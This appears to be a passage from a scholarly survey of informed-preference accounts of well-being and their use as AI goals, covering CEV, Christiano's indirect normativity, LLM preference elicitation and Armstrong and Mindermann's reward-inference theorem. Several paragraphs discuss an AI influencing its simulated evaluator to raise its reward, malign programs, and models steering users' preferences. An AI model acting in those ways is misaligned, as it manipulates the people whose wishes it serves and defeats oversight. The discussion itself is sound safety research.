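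Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has mostly moved Sobel's second objection into the problem of building the model. He also doesn't know how a model could judge conscious experiences accurately without being conscious itself. He compares doing so to modeling things getting wet without modeling any water.

Crazy88 and the co-author admit that the parliament doesn't clearly answer Sobel's fourth objection, which is that an advisor used to a far better life may think the actual person would be better off dead. If all the parliament's members had led wonderful lives, they might share this bias and vote unanimously for death.

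Yudkowsky suspects that the bias comes from judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's own position, as prospect theory describes. Loss aversion doesn't explain the advisor's verdict, as the scores of 60 and 1,000 showed, but Yudkowsky's remedy could still work. The AI has to replace these relative judgments with a consistent scale anyway, and it can give the corrected model an accurate picture of how the actual person experiences life. If an ordinary life is better than death on that scale, it stays better however good the advisor's own life has been.

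Another commenter thinks the advisor would recommend raising the person to its own level rather than killing them. That may be right, but a person who declined would still need the advisor to judge their ordinary life fairly.

The members may also have interests of their own. One commenter worries that they would prolong the debate to keep existing, or steer the person toward becoming like them. The parliament therefore needs some assurance of its members' goodwill, just as Shemmer's account needed it for a single advisor.

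Bargaining can make ill will especially dangerous, as Thomas Cederborg pointed out about the version for humanity. In Bostrom's original parliament, members negotiate on the understanding that if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, will decide everything. Suppose 1 percent of them sincerely want to make everyone else miserable. Let a good outcome be worth 1 to the others, an outcome with nothing good or bad in it 0, and the misery −100. If negotiations fail, the others can expect:

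0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is negative, so they would do better to give the hostile members all the resources in exchange for a promise to do no harm. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. A parliament for one person would have the same weakness if a few of their possible selves hated them.

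### Christiano's simulated person

Yudkowsky's procedure leaves programmers to decide what counts as knowing more, or as being the person one wishes to be. The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to leave such decisions to the person. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes the name from Bostrom's term for specifying a goal indirectly, by describing a way to find it. The scheme works roughly as follows:

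1. Record a long string of data that a person produces, for example by typing.
2. Consider the programs that could have produced the string, and treat shorter programs as more probable. The most probable program should behave like the person.
3. Imagine this simulated person in a setting with vast computing power and as much time to reflect as they want.
4. Define the AI's utility as the number that the simulated person eventually outputs.

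The person could choose the number by first deciding what matters and then working out how well the real world is doing by that standard. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* uses a simpler formula based on the same idea. It defines the utility of a world as how good Christiano would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

The simulation would take an extraordinarily long time to run, but the AI only has to make good guesses about its result. For instance, it might reasonably guess that the person would not give a high number to a world in which the AI had killed everyone. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

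Mitchell Porter (2012), in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objects that the scheme leaves all the hard work to simulated people. He proposes that researchers explain how humans make decisions, work out how that process would improve itself by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. Someone replied that nobody yet had a workable way to do this, and that a capable AI could estimate what a simulated person would say without emulating a whole brain. The reply is fair, but an estimate of what someone would conclude after centuries of thought could easily be wrong, and nobody could check it.

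The second step may also pick out the wrong program. A person's keyboard and surroundings help produce the recording, so it isn't obvious where the program for the person ends. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the shortest program that performs a task may do it in a roundabout way that introduces malign behavior. Such a program might match everything the person typed and still behave very differently in the imaginary setting, which the recording doesn't cover.

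Another difficulty is that the AI has an incentive to make the number high. If the simulated person tries to predict what the AI will do, the AI may be able to influence the number by choosing how to behave, even though it can't communicate with them. The person could refuse to think about the AI, but they might need to understand it to give it a sensible goal.

*An argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano agreed a further argument against his scheme was serious. The post leaves that argument for readers to work out, though replies connect it to blackmail. One reply adds that blackmail also threatens many other AI designs, so it may not be a weakness specific to Christiano's scheme.

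It is also hard to argue that Christiano's scheme tolerates error as personal CEV does as a method, because the simulated person's output is the AI's goal and the AI has no reason to correct it. But the reflection could go wrong. The person might become obsessed with something during centuries alone, or give in to social pressure if they had company. If we would call the resulting number a mistake, we must be judging it by some standard other than the output itself.

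Christiano later worked on a version in which people living in the real world decide what they want while their AI protects them. He worried that people in the imaginary setting would be very unlike real people and might reach different conclusions. He also worried that an AI could become powerful without being able to reason about such an abstract definition.

### Checking the answer

Errors in personal or global CEV are easier to tolerate if someone can catch the serious ones before the AI acts. But if the ancient Greeks had inspected the results of their CEV, they would have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and might have overruled it. Without that inspection, a programming error could have destroyed them. Arbital suggests that one person could look at the result and tell the programmers only whether to proceed. This limits the programmers' temptation to rewrite the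 answer, but that person would still judge it by present-day values.

Yudkowsky also considers what to do if 90 percent of people, however well informed, would want a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. He suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result for humanity. If they reject it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore others' welfare if it had the power. The contributors would then vote again, and a second rejection would make the AI shut down. This gives a small group a veto over everyone else's informed wishes, although one purpose of CEV was to avoid giving programmers special influence. It may still be a sensible precaution.

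Whose wishes to extrapolate is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky would include every living human, partly because this is a simple rule that covers everyone who could object. A commenter on Arbital replies that others could argue for including the dead or future generations, or for giving more weight to people who already have more influence, and doubts that any of these options is the obvious one to agree on.

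CEV's supporters have long regarded it as something to attempt late, if at all. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, lists it as a candidate for the best solution, but warns that it may be very difficult to implement and looks for easier alternatives. Yudkowsky recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks, and that its builders agree in advance to try CEV afterward. By 2023 he thought humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV, even if they had a long time to deliberate. LessWrong's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, presents it mainly as an argument that programmers should not rely on their own description of what people want.

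## Estimating informed preferences with language models

A language model can estimate what a person would want on reflection by talking to them. It can question them until they have thought through what they want, or ask what they would want if they turned out to be wrong about something. It can also guess, without asking, what they would approve of if they thought about it. These methods are much easier than extrapolating a person's volition, and they don't require simulating a person through centuries of reflection, as Christiano's scheme would, which nobody can do. But the model's questions can influence the answers, and its guesses may attribute to people wishes they don't have.

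### Learning a reward from a conversation

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a system that questions people who may not yet have worked out what they want. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated character pick apples and collect garbage in a small grid of orchards that it shared with three others. Each participant taught the system to recognize when the character was behaving respectfully:

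1. The system sorted examples of the character's behavior into groups and showed the participant a typical one from each. The participant explained why it was or wasn't respectful.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others they might consider.
3. The participant responded. If their idea of respect had changed, they went through the examples again.
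4. The system picked the new example that the model was least sure about, and the participant explained their view of it.
5. The model used the whole conversation to judge new behavior, and its verdict served as the reward.

In step 4, uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the two verdicts. If the model assigns "respectful" a probability of 90 percent for one example and 55 percent for another, its uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2 for the first and 1 − (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.9 for the second, so the question is about the second example.

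Participants then judged 50 examples, and Blair and colleagues checked how well the reward matched their judgments on 20 that the system hadn't learned from. In a second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The table compares the system with one that collected people's explanations but had no reflective conversation with them, and with simple neural networks trained on judgments alone:

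| | Respectful behavior | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own judgments | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's judgments | 48% | 77% |

The first column averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The reflective conversation also did better than the networks, but only for respect. Participants understood respect in very different ways. One looked only at whether the characters stayed in their own part of the grid, while three others each considered seven features. For the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, 30 plain judgments worked better than a conversation. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, so a newer system might well do better.

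In interviews, several participants said that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Participants judged the test examples after the conversation, so the system may have scored well partly because it had moved their judgments toward features it had suggested. Blair and colleagues report that the conversation helped even when people's opinions stayed fixed, which suggests that it also helped them express views they already had. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying the suggestions at random. If people came to care about whichever feature the model mentioned to them, such as garbage, the system would be creating some of the preferences it was measuring.

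The participants decided when they had thought enough, but the model chose most of what they thought about. The study allowed only one extra round, which a third of the first group took. Apart from an explanation of the rules at the start, the participants learned no new facts, so the result is closer to Rawls's careful reflection than to full information.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that as a conversation gets longer, it becomes harder to distinguish what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. User satisfaction doesn't prove that the model understood them, since it may have subtly manipulated them. Edelman and colleagues prefer methods that start from a definition of what counts as a value. In one such method, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such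 as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The questions go beyond slogans such as "pro-life" to what the person would pay attention to when choosing how to respond, such as whether their words are kind. The method leaves out anything people want only as a means to something else.

This should make the interviews less vulnerable to slogans, but it means researchers decide in advance which answers count. Edelman and colleagues reply that any theory of informed preferences has this problem, because a person's preferences can't determine what "full information" includes.

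### Supposing that a belief is false

Harsanyi's patient, Ron, wants medication B because he thinks it is the best treatment for his pneumonia. Instead of trying to persuade him that he is wrong, a system could ask which medication he would want if B didn't work against his type of pneumonia. If he says medication A, the system has learned his informed preference without changing his belief. It still has to find out whether B works, but that is a medical question that doesn't depend on what Ron wants.

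Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, credit this idea of eliciting counterfactual preferences to Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and consider it an improvement on ordinary feedback. People say they want accurate answers from AI, but they tend to rate answers higher when those answers fit what they already believe.

Kazeev and Phan still think it is only a partial solution, because people's existing beliefs can affect their answers to hypothetical questions too. A father who distrusts a vaccine might say he would refuse it for his daughter even if it were safe, because he can't really imagine that it is safe. They also object that the method makes an AI's accuracy depend on what people prefer instead of on the facts. They would make accuracy a fixed requirement, along with honesty and obedience to the law, and test it with measures such as forecasting scores. They think an AI should be as useful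 as it can within these limits, but never break them to please or benefit anyone.

Their second objection is a good one against a company that hopes to make its chatbot truthful by asking users what they would prefer. It has less force in Ron's case, where the system checks the facts separately and asks him only what he wants. Kazeev and Phan themselves rely on informed preferences. They let the user's goal determine what counts as a good outcome, and suggest that systems learn "what humans would prefer given accurate information about consequences".

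Kazeev and Phan's fixed requirements conflict with a full-information account when a lie would help someone. Suppose Ron would be more likely to finish his course of medication if the system exaggerated its chance of success. A fully informed Ron might want his actual self to hear the exaggeration. Kazeev and Phan would still forbid it, but they would let the system choose what to emphasize and when, as an honest doctor might. They also object to CEV because it would permit deception if idealized humanity approved.

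Whoever writes the hypothetical questions also decides which beliefs to challenge. A system could ask the woman with the bad knee what she would want if surgery were less effective than she thinks, but never ask about its risks, which are also lower than she thinks. Her answer could then be misleading even if the question was fair.

The method also can't replace experience. If a system asks the orphan monk whether he would leave the monastery if he were going to love being a cook, he may say yes, but the question assumes the change that the system was trying to predict. Kazeev and Phan argue about the method but don't test it, so they don't measure how often people's hypothetical answers match what they choose once they learn the truth.

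### Endorsement on reflection

Some developers instruct a model to work out what users would approve of. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts only forms of reliance on them "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but a person who has said they want to improve their skills may not endorse relying on Claude to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support.

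Anthropic doesn't specify how long this reflection would last or what the person would know, so Claude has to decide, often without asking. Anthropic limits this discretion by telling Claude not to make "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants" and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. A full-information account would give priority to the user's informed wish, whereas Anthropic mostly has Claude follow the actual one.

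According to Anthropic's current web page for *Claude's Constitution*, the document plays a crucial role in training, but Claude's behavior might not always match it. One could test the instruction about reliance by asking users months later whether they were glad to have relied on Claude as they did. But reliance could change their answers. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for company might sincerely approve of the dependence, much as Carlsmith's altruist approved of the novel that had made her an egoist.

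OpenAI is more reluctant to have models act on a view of what is good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of its published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It has also released tests of how well models follow its rules. A high score would show that a model obeys the rules, but not that users would approve of its answers if they knew more.

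Following instructions still takes some guesswork. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. The user can easily correct a wrong guess about what they want now, but they may have no idea whether a guess about their informed preferences is right.

Some evidence suggests that models are too quick to decide for people. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports how several models handled 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When the models' stored memory about the user was neutral, they almost always explained the trade-off, and chose for the user in at most 3 percent of answers. When the memory included a preference for short answers, a Gemini model chose for the user 38 percent of the time and a DeepSeek model 33 percent. Other models were less affected, one hardly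 at all.

The effect was larger when the researchers added a preference to the memory. The DeepSeek model then chose for the user in 95 percent of answers and the Gemini model in 80 percent. One Gemini answer, to a user with two young children, recommended the train to Edinburgh, partly because it was better for their carbon footprint, and made no case for flying. Someone who likes short answers may still want to hear what they would be giving up, and they can't correct an assumption that the answer doesn't show.

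### Checking the predictions

One remedy is to show people what the model has inferred. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tested this with about 450 people who considered moral dilemmas and about as many who considered movies. Some participants could affirm or remove a model's plain-language inferences about their preferences. The researchers measured whether this helped predict choices that the model hadn't learned from. They also asked participants to rate two models' predictions when the models disagreed.

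This tests whether a model describes people in a way they recognize, which is useful if the model will act for them. But people can recognize a description of their preferences even when those preferences are uninformed. Ron would probably agree that he prefers medication B, and a model that had learned this from him would correctly predict that he will ask for it.

Researchers could test predictions of informed preferences directly by having a model predict, before each patient uses a decision aid, what that patient will choose afterward. They could then compare the model's accuracy with that of assuming nobody will change their mind. Even a very good model would make mistakes, since Benjamin and colleagues' students often reached different final choices when they reconsidered their gambles a few weeks later.

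Such a test needs real people, but some researchers now use language models in their place. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. It also raises concerns about the growing use of language models to evaluate other models. If one model judged another's prediction of what Ron would want, without anyone asking Ron, both models might make the same mistake.

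### Limiting how a system changes people

Developers could also make sure that a system doesn't leave people worse informed, whether or not it can predict what they would ideally want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should put limits on that influence. One of these limits, which they call epistemic integrity, applies to every belief that affects a person's preferences:

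E[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ)

Here *b*ₜ is the belief at time *t*, and its error measures how far the belief is from what the evidence supports. E stands for expected value, so the condition is that the system must not be expected to increase the error from one step to the next.

Suppose a man thinks an operation has a 20 percent risk of complications, when the true figure is 5 percent. Measured by the squared difference, his error is 0.15² = 0.0225. A conversation with the system is equally likely to change his estimate to 10 percent, with an error of 0.0025, or to 25 percent, with an error of 0.04. The expected error after the conversation is 0.02125, which is lower than 0.0225, so the conversation is allowed, even though it has a 50 percent chance of making his estimate worse.

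Kanwal and Tran apply the condition only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements, and recommend caution where evidence is limited. The system should at least not make factual errors worse, and it may help correct them where there is reliable evidence.

A system that acted on a prediction of Ron's ideal choice would try to get him medication A. To satisfy epistemic integrity, a system only has to avoid making him more wrong about the two drugs, so it doesn't need to know what a fully informed Ron would want, or which of several informed versions of him to consult. But a system that does nothing satisfies this condition, and Ron may go on asking for B. A system that corrected only one of the two errors made by the woman with the bad knee would also satisfy it, and might lead her to a worse choice.

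A system can also steer people without misinforming them. Carlsmith's novel turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods, so recommending it could satisfy epistemic integrity. Kanwal and Tran have a separate requirement for such cases, called bounded influence. It limits how far the person's expected preferences under the system can differ from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. One limit applies to each step and another to the total. This might rule out the novel, but it might also rule out a book that turned egoists into altruists just as quickly.

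They also propose judging what happened by the person's preferences at the end. This has the same weakness as asking a dependent user whether they approve of their dependence, although bounded influence would limit how far the system could change those preferences first.

Within these limits, Kanwal and Tran's system would still try to maximize its best estimate of the person's well-being. If it were confident that A was better for Ron, it might arrange for the pharmacy to stock only A, which it could do without making any of his beliefs less accurate. Kanwal and Tran add that a system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, but this offers less protection when the system is confident and mistaken.

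Kanwal and Tran present a formal sketch but no experiments. Developers would have to decide which beliefs matter, what evidence to trust and how much influence to allow. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have been without the system works badly for someone with an addiction. A system that hardly changed this person's preferences would stay within the limit on influence but leave them addicted, while one that helped them quit might exceed it. To allow the second system, developers would have to decide that losing the craving was an improvement.

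## The assumption that the idealized chooser plans rationally

Developers who count losing a craving as an improvement assume that the craving was never part of what the person valued. They can't check this however long they watch the person, because any behavior is compatible with any values, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved. An idealized self's choices are behavior too, so the proof also applies to theories that define a person's good by those choices.

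### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows a person's whole policy, *π*, and so can predict everything they will do. The observer still has to split the policy into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

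The proof uses a planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. This planner produces *π* when it receives *R*, so the pair fits. A woman who eats a salad every day may love salads, hate them or care only about something unrelated, provided that her planner leads her to eat salad regardless.

Nobody plans like this, but to rule it out an observer has to assume something about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They also describe three simple pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy:

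- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The person values nothing and does what they do anyway.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever is done.** Each action the person takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
- **A greedy planner and its reward with both signs reversed.** Each action the person takes earns −1, every other action earns 0, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. The person gets everything wrong.

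Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the predicted behavior unchanged for any pair, including a sensible one. Let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*, because the two minus signs cancel. So for every plausible account of what someone values, there is another that predicts the same behavior but on which they value the opposite.

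Observing the person in new environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust discuss a milder one, in which several reward functions fit the behavior of someone who plans well. They cite a proof that observing such a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. But that proof assumes the planner is known. If the planner is unknown, the reversed pair correctly predicts what the person does in the second environment too.

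The ambiguity can be costly for a system that acts on someone's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost by regret, here the reward a policy loses compared with the best one. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever policy *π* a system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible:

max over *R* of Reg(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *π′* and *R* of Reg(*π′*, *R*)

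Suppose a system must order either a donut or a café meal for a woman whose tastes it doesn't know, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. Its regret is 2 at worst, when it orders the option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1. It can't guarantee less, because favoring either option increases its expected regret if she prefers the other.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

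When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They argue that this measure doesn't favor the sensible pair.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and converting a policy into a degenerate pair, or a pair into a policy, adds at most 100 bits. Applying the planner to the reward function in any fitting pair produces the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be shorter than 999,900 bits, or it would give a shorter program for the policy. The degenerate pairs can be built from the policy in at most 1,000,100 bits, so they are within 200 bits of the simplest fitting pair.

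Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible pair to be longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias. If it were only 20 bits longer than a degenerate pair, a rule that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit would make it about a million times less probable.

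This part of the argument is a conjecture. An anonymous reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper considered the simplicity result its main contribution, since the regret bound was already known. The reviewer objected that an early version simply assumed that information about biases would be complex even for someone who knew the policy, but later found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing.

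The sensible pair could still be slightly simpler than the degenerate ones, because people's behavior may really come from wants and ways of deciding, and the shortest program for a policy might then already contain both. But reversing the pair's signs would add only a few bits, and the reversed version might even be shorter in a programming language that wrote rewards as costs. If we chose the simplest pair, a difference of a couple of minus signs would then decide between a person's values and their opposite.

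The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this matters more for preferences than for physics. A theory on which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts would fit every observation equally well, and an engineer could use either theory. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI trying to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it used. A commenter gives the example of a coffee drinker who may want coffee, or may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it. A system could also infer that people want heroin, since those who try it want more, and that they are mistaken to avoid it.

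### Applying the result to an idealized chooser

A defender of a full-information account can say that they never assumed actual people were rational, only that their idealized selves would be. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss this response, and the following derivation extends their result beyond what they claim. Stated in their terms, the definition has three steps:

1. Start with the person's actual policy, *π*.
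2. Apply an idealization procedure, *I*, to get the policy of the idealized self, *π*\* = *I*(*π*).
3. Choose a reward function, *R*, for which a rational planner would produce *π*\*. This *R* represents the person's good.

The theorem holds for every policy, so it holds for *π*\*. Every reward function fits the idealized policy under some planner, and all three degenerate pairs fit it too. Idealizing gives us a different policy to split into a planner and a reward function, but no way to choose the split. The definition gives a sensible answer only because the third step assumes a rational planner. The definition therefore depends on two assumptions, one about the procedure and one about the planner, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

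Assuming that the chooser plans rationally is also not very informative by itself, because any policy, however erratic, is perfectly rational for someone who wants to act exactly that way. To exclude this possibility, the definition has to limit what can be rewarded, for instance to outcomes such as good health.

Several reward functions may fit a person's behavior even if we assume that she plans rationally. If every outcome is worth 0, any choice is rational, so that reward function fits all behavior. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always explain behavior as optimal by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. This fits perfectly but can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a woman walks six blocks to a café for lunch. She may value the lunch, or each step of the walk. Either would explain the trip, but only the first gives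 a helpful system a reason to have the lunch delivered. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, even slightly confusing what people value for its own sake with what they value as a means can cause severe misalignment.

### A donut or the café

Evans and colleagues' Alice sets out for a vegetarian café and gives in to a donut on the way. Suppose she always chooses the café when she is calm and always chooses the donut when she is hungry and standing outside the store. We could idealize her in two ways:

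- The calm idealization has her choose as she would after a rest and a snack. She then picks the café in both situations.
- The hungry idealization has her choose with her hunger fully present, because someone who isn't hungry may not appreciate how good the donut would be. She then picks the donut in both situations.

Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable frame of mind favors a calm chooser. But Sidgwick wanted the idealized self's forecast to be emotional as well as intellectual, which gives some support to letting the chooser be hungry. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" and answers that the facts don't settle it.

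The table shows rewards that fit each idealized policy under three planners:

| Planner | Calm idealization (always the café) | Hungry idealization (always the donut) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | café 1, donut 0 | café 0, donut 1 |
| Ignores rewards | café 0, donut 0 | café 0, donut 0 |
| Picks the lower reward | café −1, donut 0 | café 0, donut −1 |

The planner that picks the higher reward is both rational and greedy here, because a single choice leaves nothing to plan ahead for. A system that used the calm idealization and a rational planner would send Alice to the café. It would buy her a donut if it kept the calm idealization but assumed that she picks the lower reward, or if it used the hungry idealization and a rational planner. So someone who knew only the system's recommendation couldn't tell which assumptions had produced it.

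There may also be nothing to correct. If the café earns 1 when Alice is calm and the donut earns 1 when she is hungry, a rational planner produces her actual policy, and she makes no mistakes. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, notes that we can describe someone who likes to eat when hungry as having either a preference that changes with hunger or a fixed preference for eating when hungry. Only the second makes it obvious that Alice's two choices are consistent.

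### What the idealization procedure can assume

A defender cannot avoid having two assumptions by making the idealization procedure remove all of Alice's mistakes. Her idealized self would then plan rationally by construction, but we need to know *R* to identify her mistakes, and *R* is what the definition was supposed to give us. In this framework, a mistake is a choice that earns less reward than another available choice. Alice's mistake is buying the donut when she is hungry if she values the café more, and going to the café when she is calm if she values the donut more.

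Railton's formula has this problem when it frees the idealized self from lapses in instrumental rationality, because nobody can identify a lapse without knowing the person's ends. Carlsmith gives the example of Ernesto, who is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to do it, though he would want himself to if he could reflect dispassionately. Most of us would call his reluctance weakness of will, but that is because we assume he values his life more than avoiding the pain.

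We can detect some mistakes, such as circular preferences among tea, coffee and water, without knowing *R*. But we can't tell from these mistakes alone which preference to change.

The alternative is to describe the procedure without mentioning mistakes. We could give Alice a list of facts, wait until her pulse drops below 70, and ask her to choose. We could do this without knowing what she values, but she might still not plan rationally.

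Suppose drinking champagne would benefit a man by 4 units tonight and the hangover would harm him by 6 tomorrow. He is calm and knows this, but he gives tomorrow only half as much weight as today. The hangover therefore counts for 3, and he drinks. If we assume that he plans rationally and weighs both days equally, we will infer that the hangover harms him by less than 4 and conclude that the champagne is good for him. In fact, when both days count equally, drinking leaves him 2 units worse off.

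A defender may reply that caring less about tomorrow is part of what the man values. That may be right, but it attributes his impatience to the reward function instead of the planner, and we can't justify doing so just by supposing that he is fully informed and calm. The assumption that he plans rationally is still separate from those two.

The assumption of rational planning is also fragile. Skalse and Abate proved that inferring rewards by assuming perfect planning is not robust to any kind of error in that assumption, whereas assuming noisy rationality is robust to several kinds. An idealized self with one remaining fault in its planning could therefore mislead us about what the person values.

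### The utility function slot

Carlsmith describes a robot called Clippy for which the problem would not arise. Clippy's programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a part of its architecture he calls a "utility function slot". Anyone who could read the slot would know what counted as a mistake for Clippy. They could give it more facts and improve its planning, then check that the slot hadn't changed. But they wouldn't need to idealize Clippy to find out what it valued, because they could just read the slot.

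Carlsmith assumes that humans, unlike Clippy, have no built-in utility function. Idealization therefore has to produce something that can play the same role, but there is nothing to check the result against. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related point about systems that try to learn people's utility functions, distinguishing uncertainty about which utility function someone has from uncertainty about whether they have one.

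A philosopher might object that people have desires, whether or not these occupy a slot. Wanting lunch at the café may involve looking forward to it and feeling disappointed to find it closed, so it isn't just a pattern of choices. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a refutation of full-information accounts. The theorem limits what can be inferred from a policy, and an account that starts from desires as states of mind can use other evidence.

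Armstrong and Mindermann agree that examining how a person reaches a decision can help identify what she wants. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her opponent probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has a stronger one. The two motives give opposite rewards but lead to the same decision. She wants the money if her decision process uses only the cards, and wants him to win if it uses only his behavior.

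However, the observer has to know which part of her decision process represents the cards and which represents her opponent, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain. Even with labels, someone would have to decide which states count as valuing something. A scan might show that hungry Alice has a strong urge for the donut, but not whether satisfying the urge would be good for her.

### Replies

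A defender might point out that the account defines a person's good, so it doesn't have to discover it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a true reward function, and show that an observer can't find it. But if someone's good is defined as whatever a rational planner would have to value to make the choices their idealized self makes, there is no hidden reward function to find. The regret bound is then no longer an objection, because it measures how badly a system might do by a reward function it doesn't know.

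This answers the charge that the definition might be inaccurate, but someone who uses idealized choices as evidence of what is good for a person can't rely on it. Anyone who adopts the definition still needs a reason for choosing this planner. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' medical example, the decision to operate depended on whether the doctor treated the patient's loss aversion as a bias or as part of what the patient valued. Each approach gives a definition of the patient's good, and the patient deserves some explanation of why the doctor is using one rather than the other.

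The defender could also drop *R* and say that whatever the idealized self would choose for the person is good for them. This avoids assuming that the idealized self plans rationally. It is enough if Alice only wants to know where to have lunch and the idealized self has considered that choice, but not if a system has to plan better than she can or compare how much two outcomes matter to her.

Another reply is that adding facts requires less knowledge of someone's values than removing errors does. To tell the thirsty person that the glass contains bleach, we need to know some chemistry but nothing about what they want. Their actual policy also specifies what they would do in every situation, including one in which somebody has just told them about the bleach. We can therefore find what they would do if informed without separating their planner from their reward function.

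I think this is the best reply for simple mistakes of fact, but it covers only some of the cases that lead people to idealize. Telling Ernesto more about boulders wouldn't help him, for example. Carlsmith introduces the idea with eight examples, and he thinks only one, about a man who doesn't know his puppy is a robot, is straightforwardly a mistake of fact.

Adding facts is also harder when a system adds them to a model of the person instead of telling the person, because the system must first separate the person's goals from their beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone at the left end of a row of cells moves left because they wrongly believe this will take them to a treasure. A learner that knows the layout and uses one standard model of choice will infer that the person values moving left from that cell, even though the move only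 leaves them where they are with a small penalty. Giving the model accurate beliefs afterward would not fix this, because the learner has already made the false belief part of the inferred goal.

Finally, a defender can accept that the rational planner is an assumption and argue that there is nothing wrong with an assumption stated openly. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The assumption that people don't systematically aim for what they value least is hardly controversial, and it is enough to exclude the reversed pair.

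Researchers already rely on such assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied language models playing three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. It estimated the models' preferences together with a fixed list of possible failings: discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating the previous action and lapsing at random.

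The preferences they inferred from standard tests did not consistently predict behavior in the games, but a model fitted to one game predicted the others with some success. This is evidence that the list is useful, but it can't show that the preferences are correct, because reversing both signs would give the same predictions in every game. Abels and colleagues avoid that result by leaving the reversed planner off the list.

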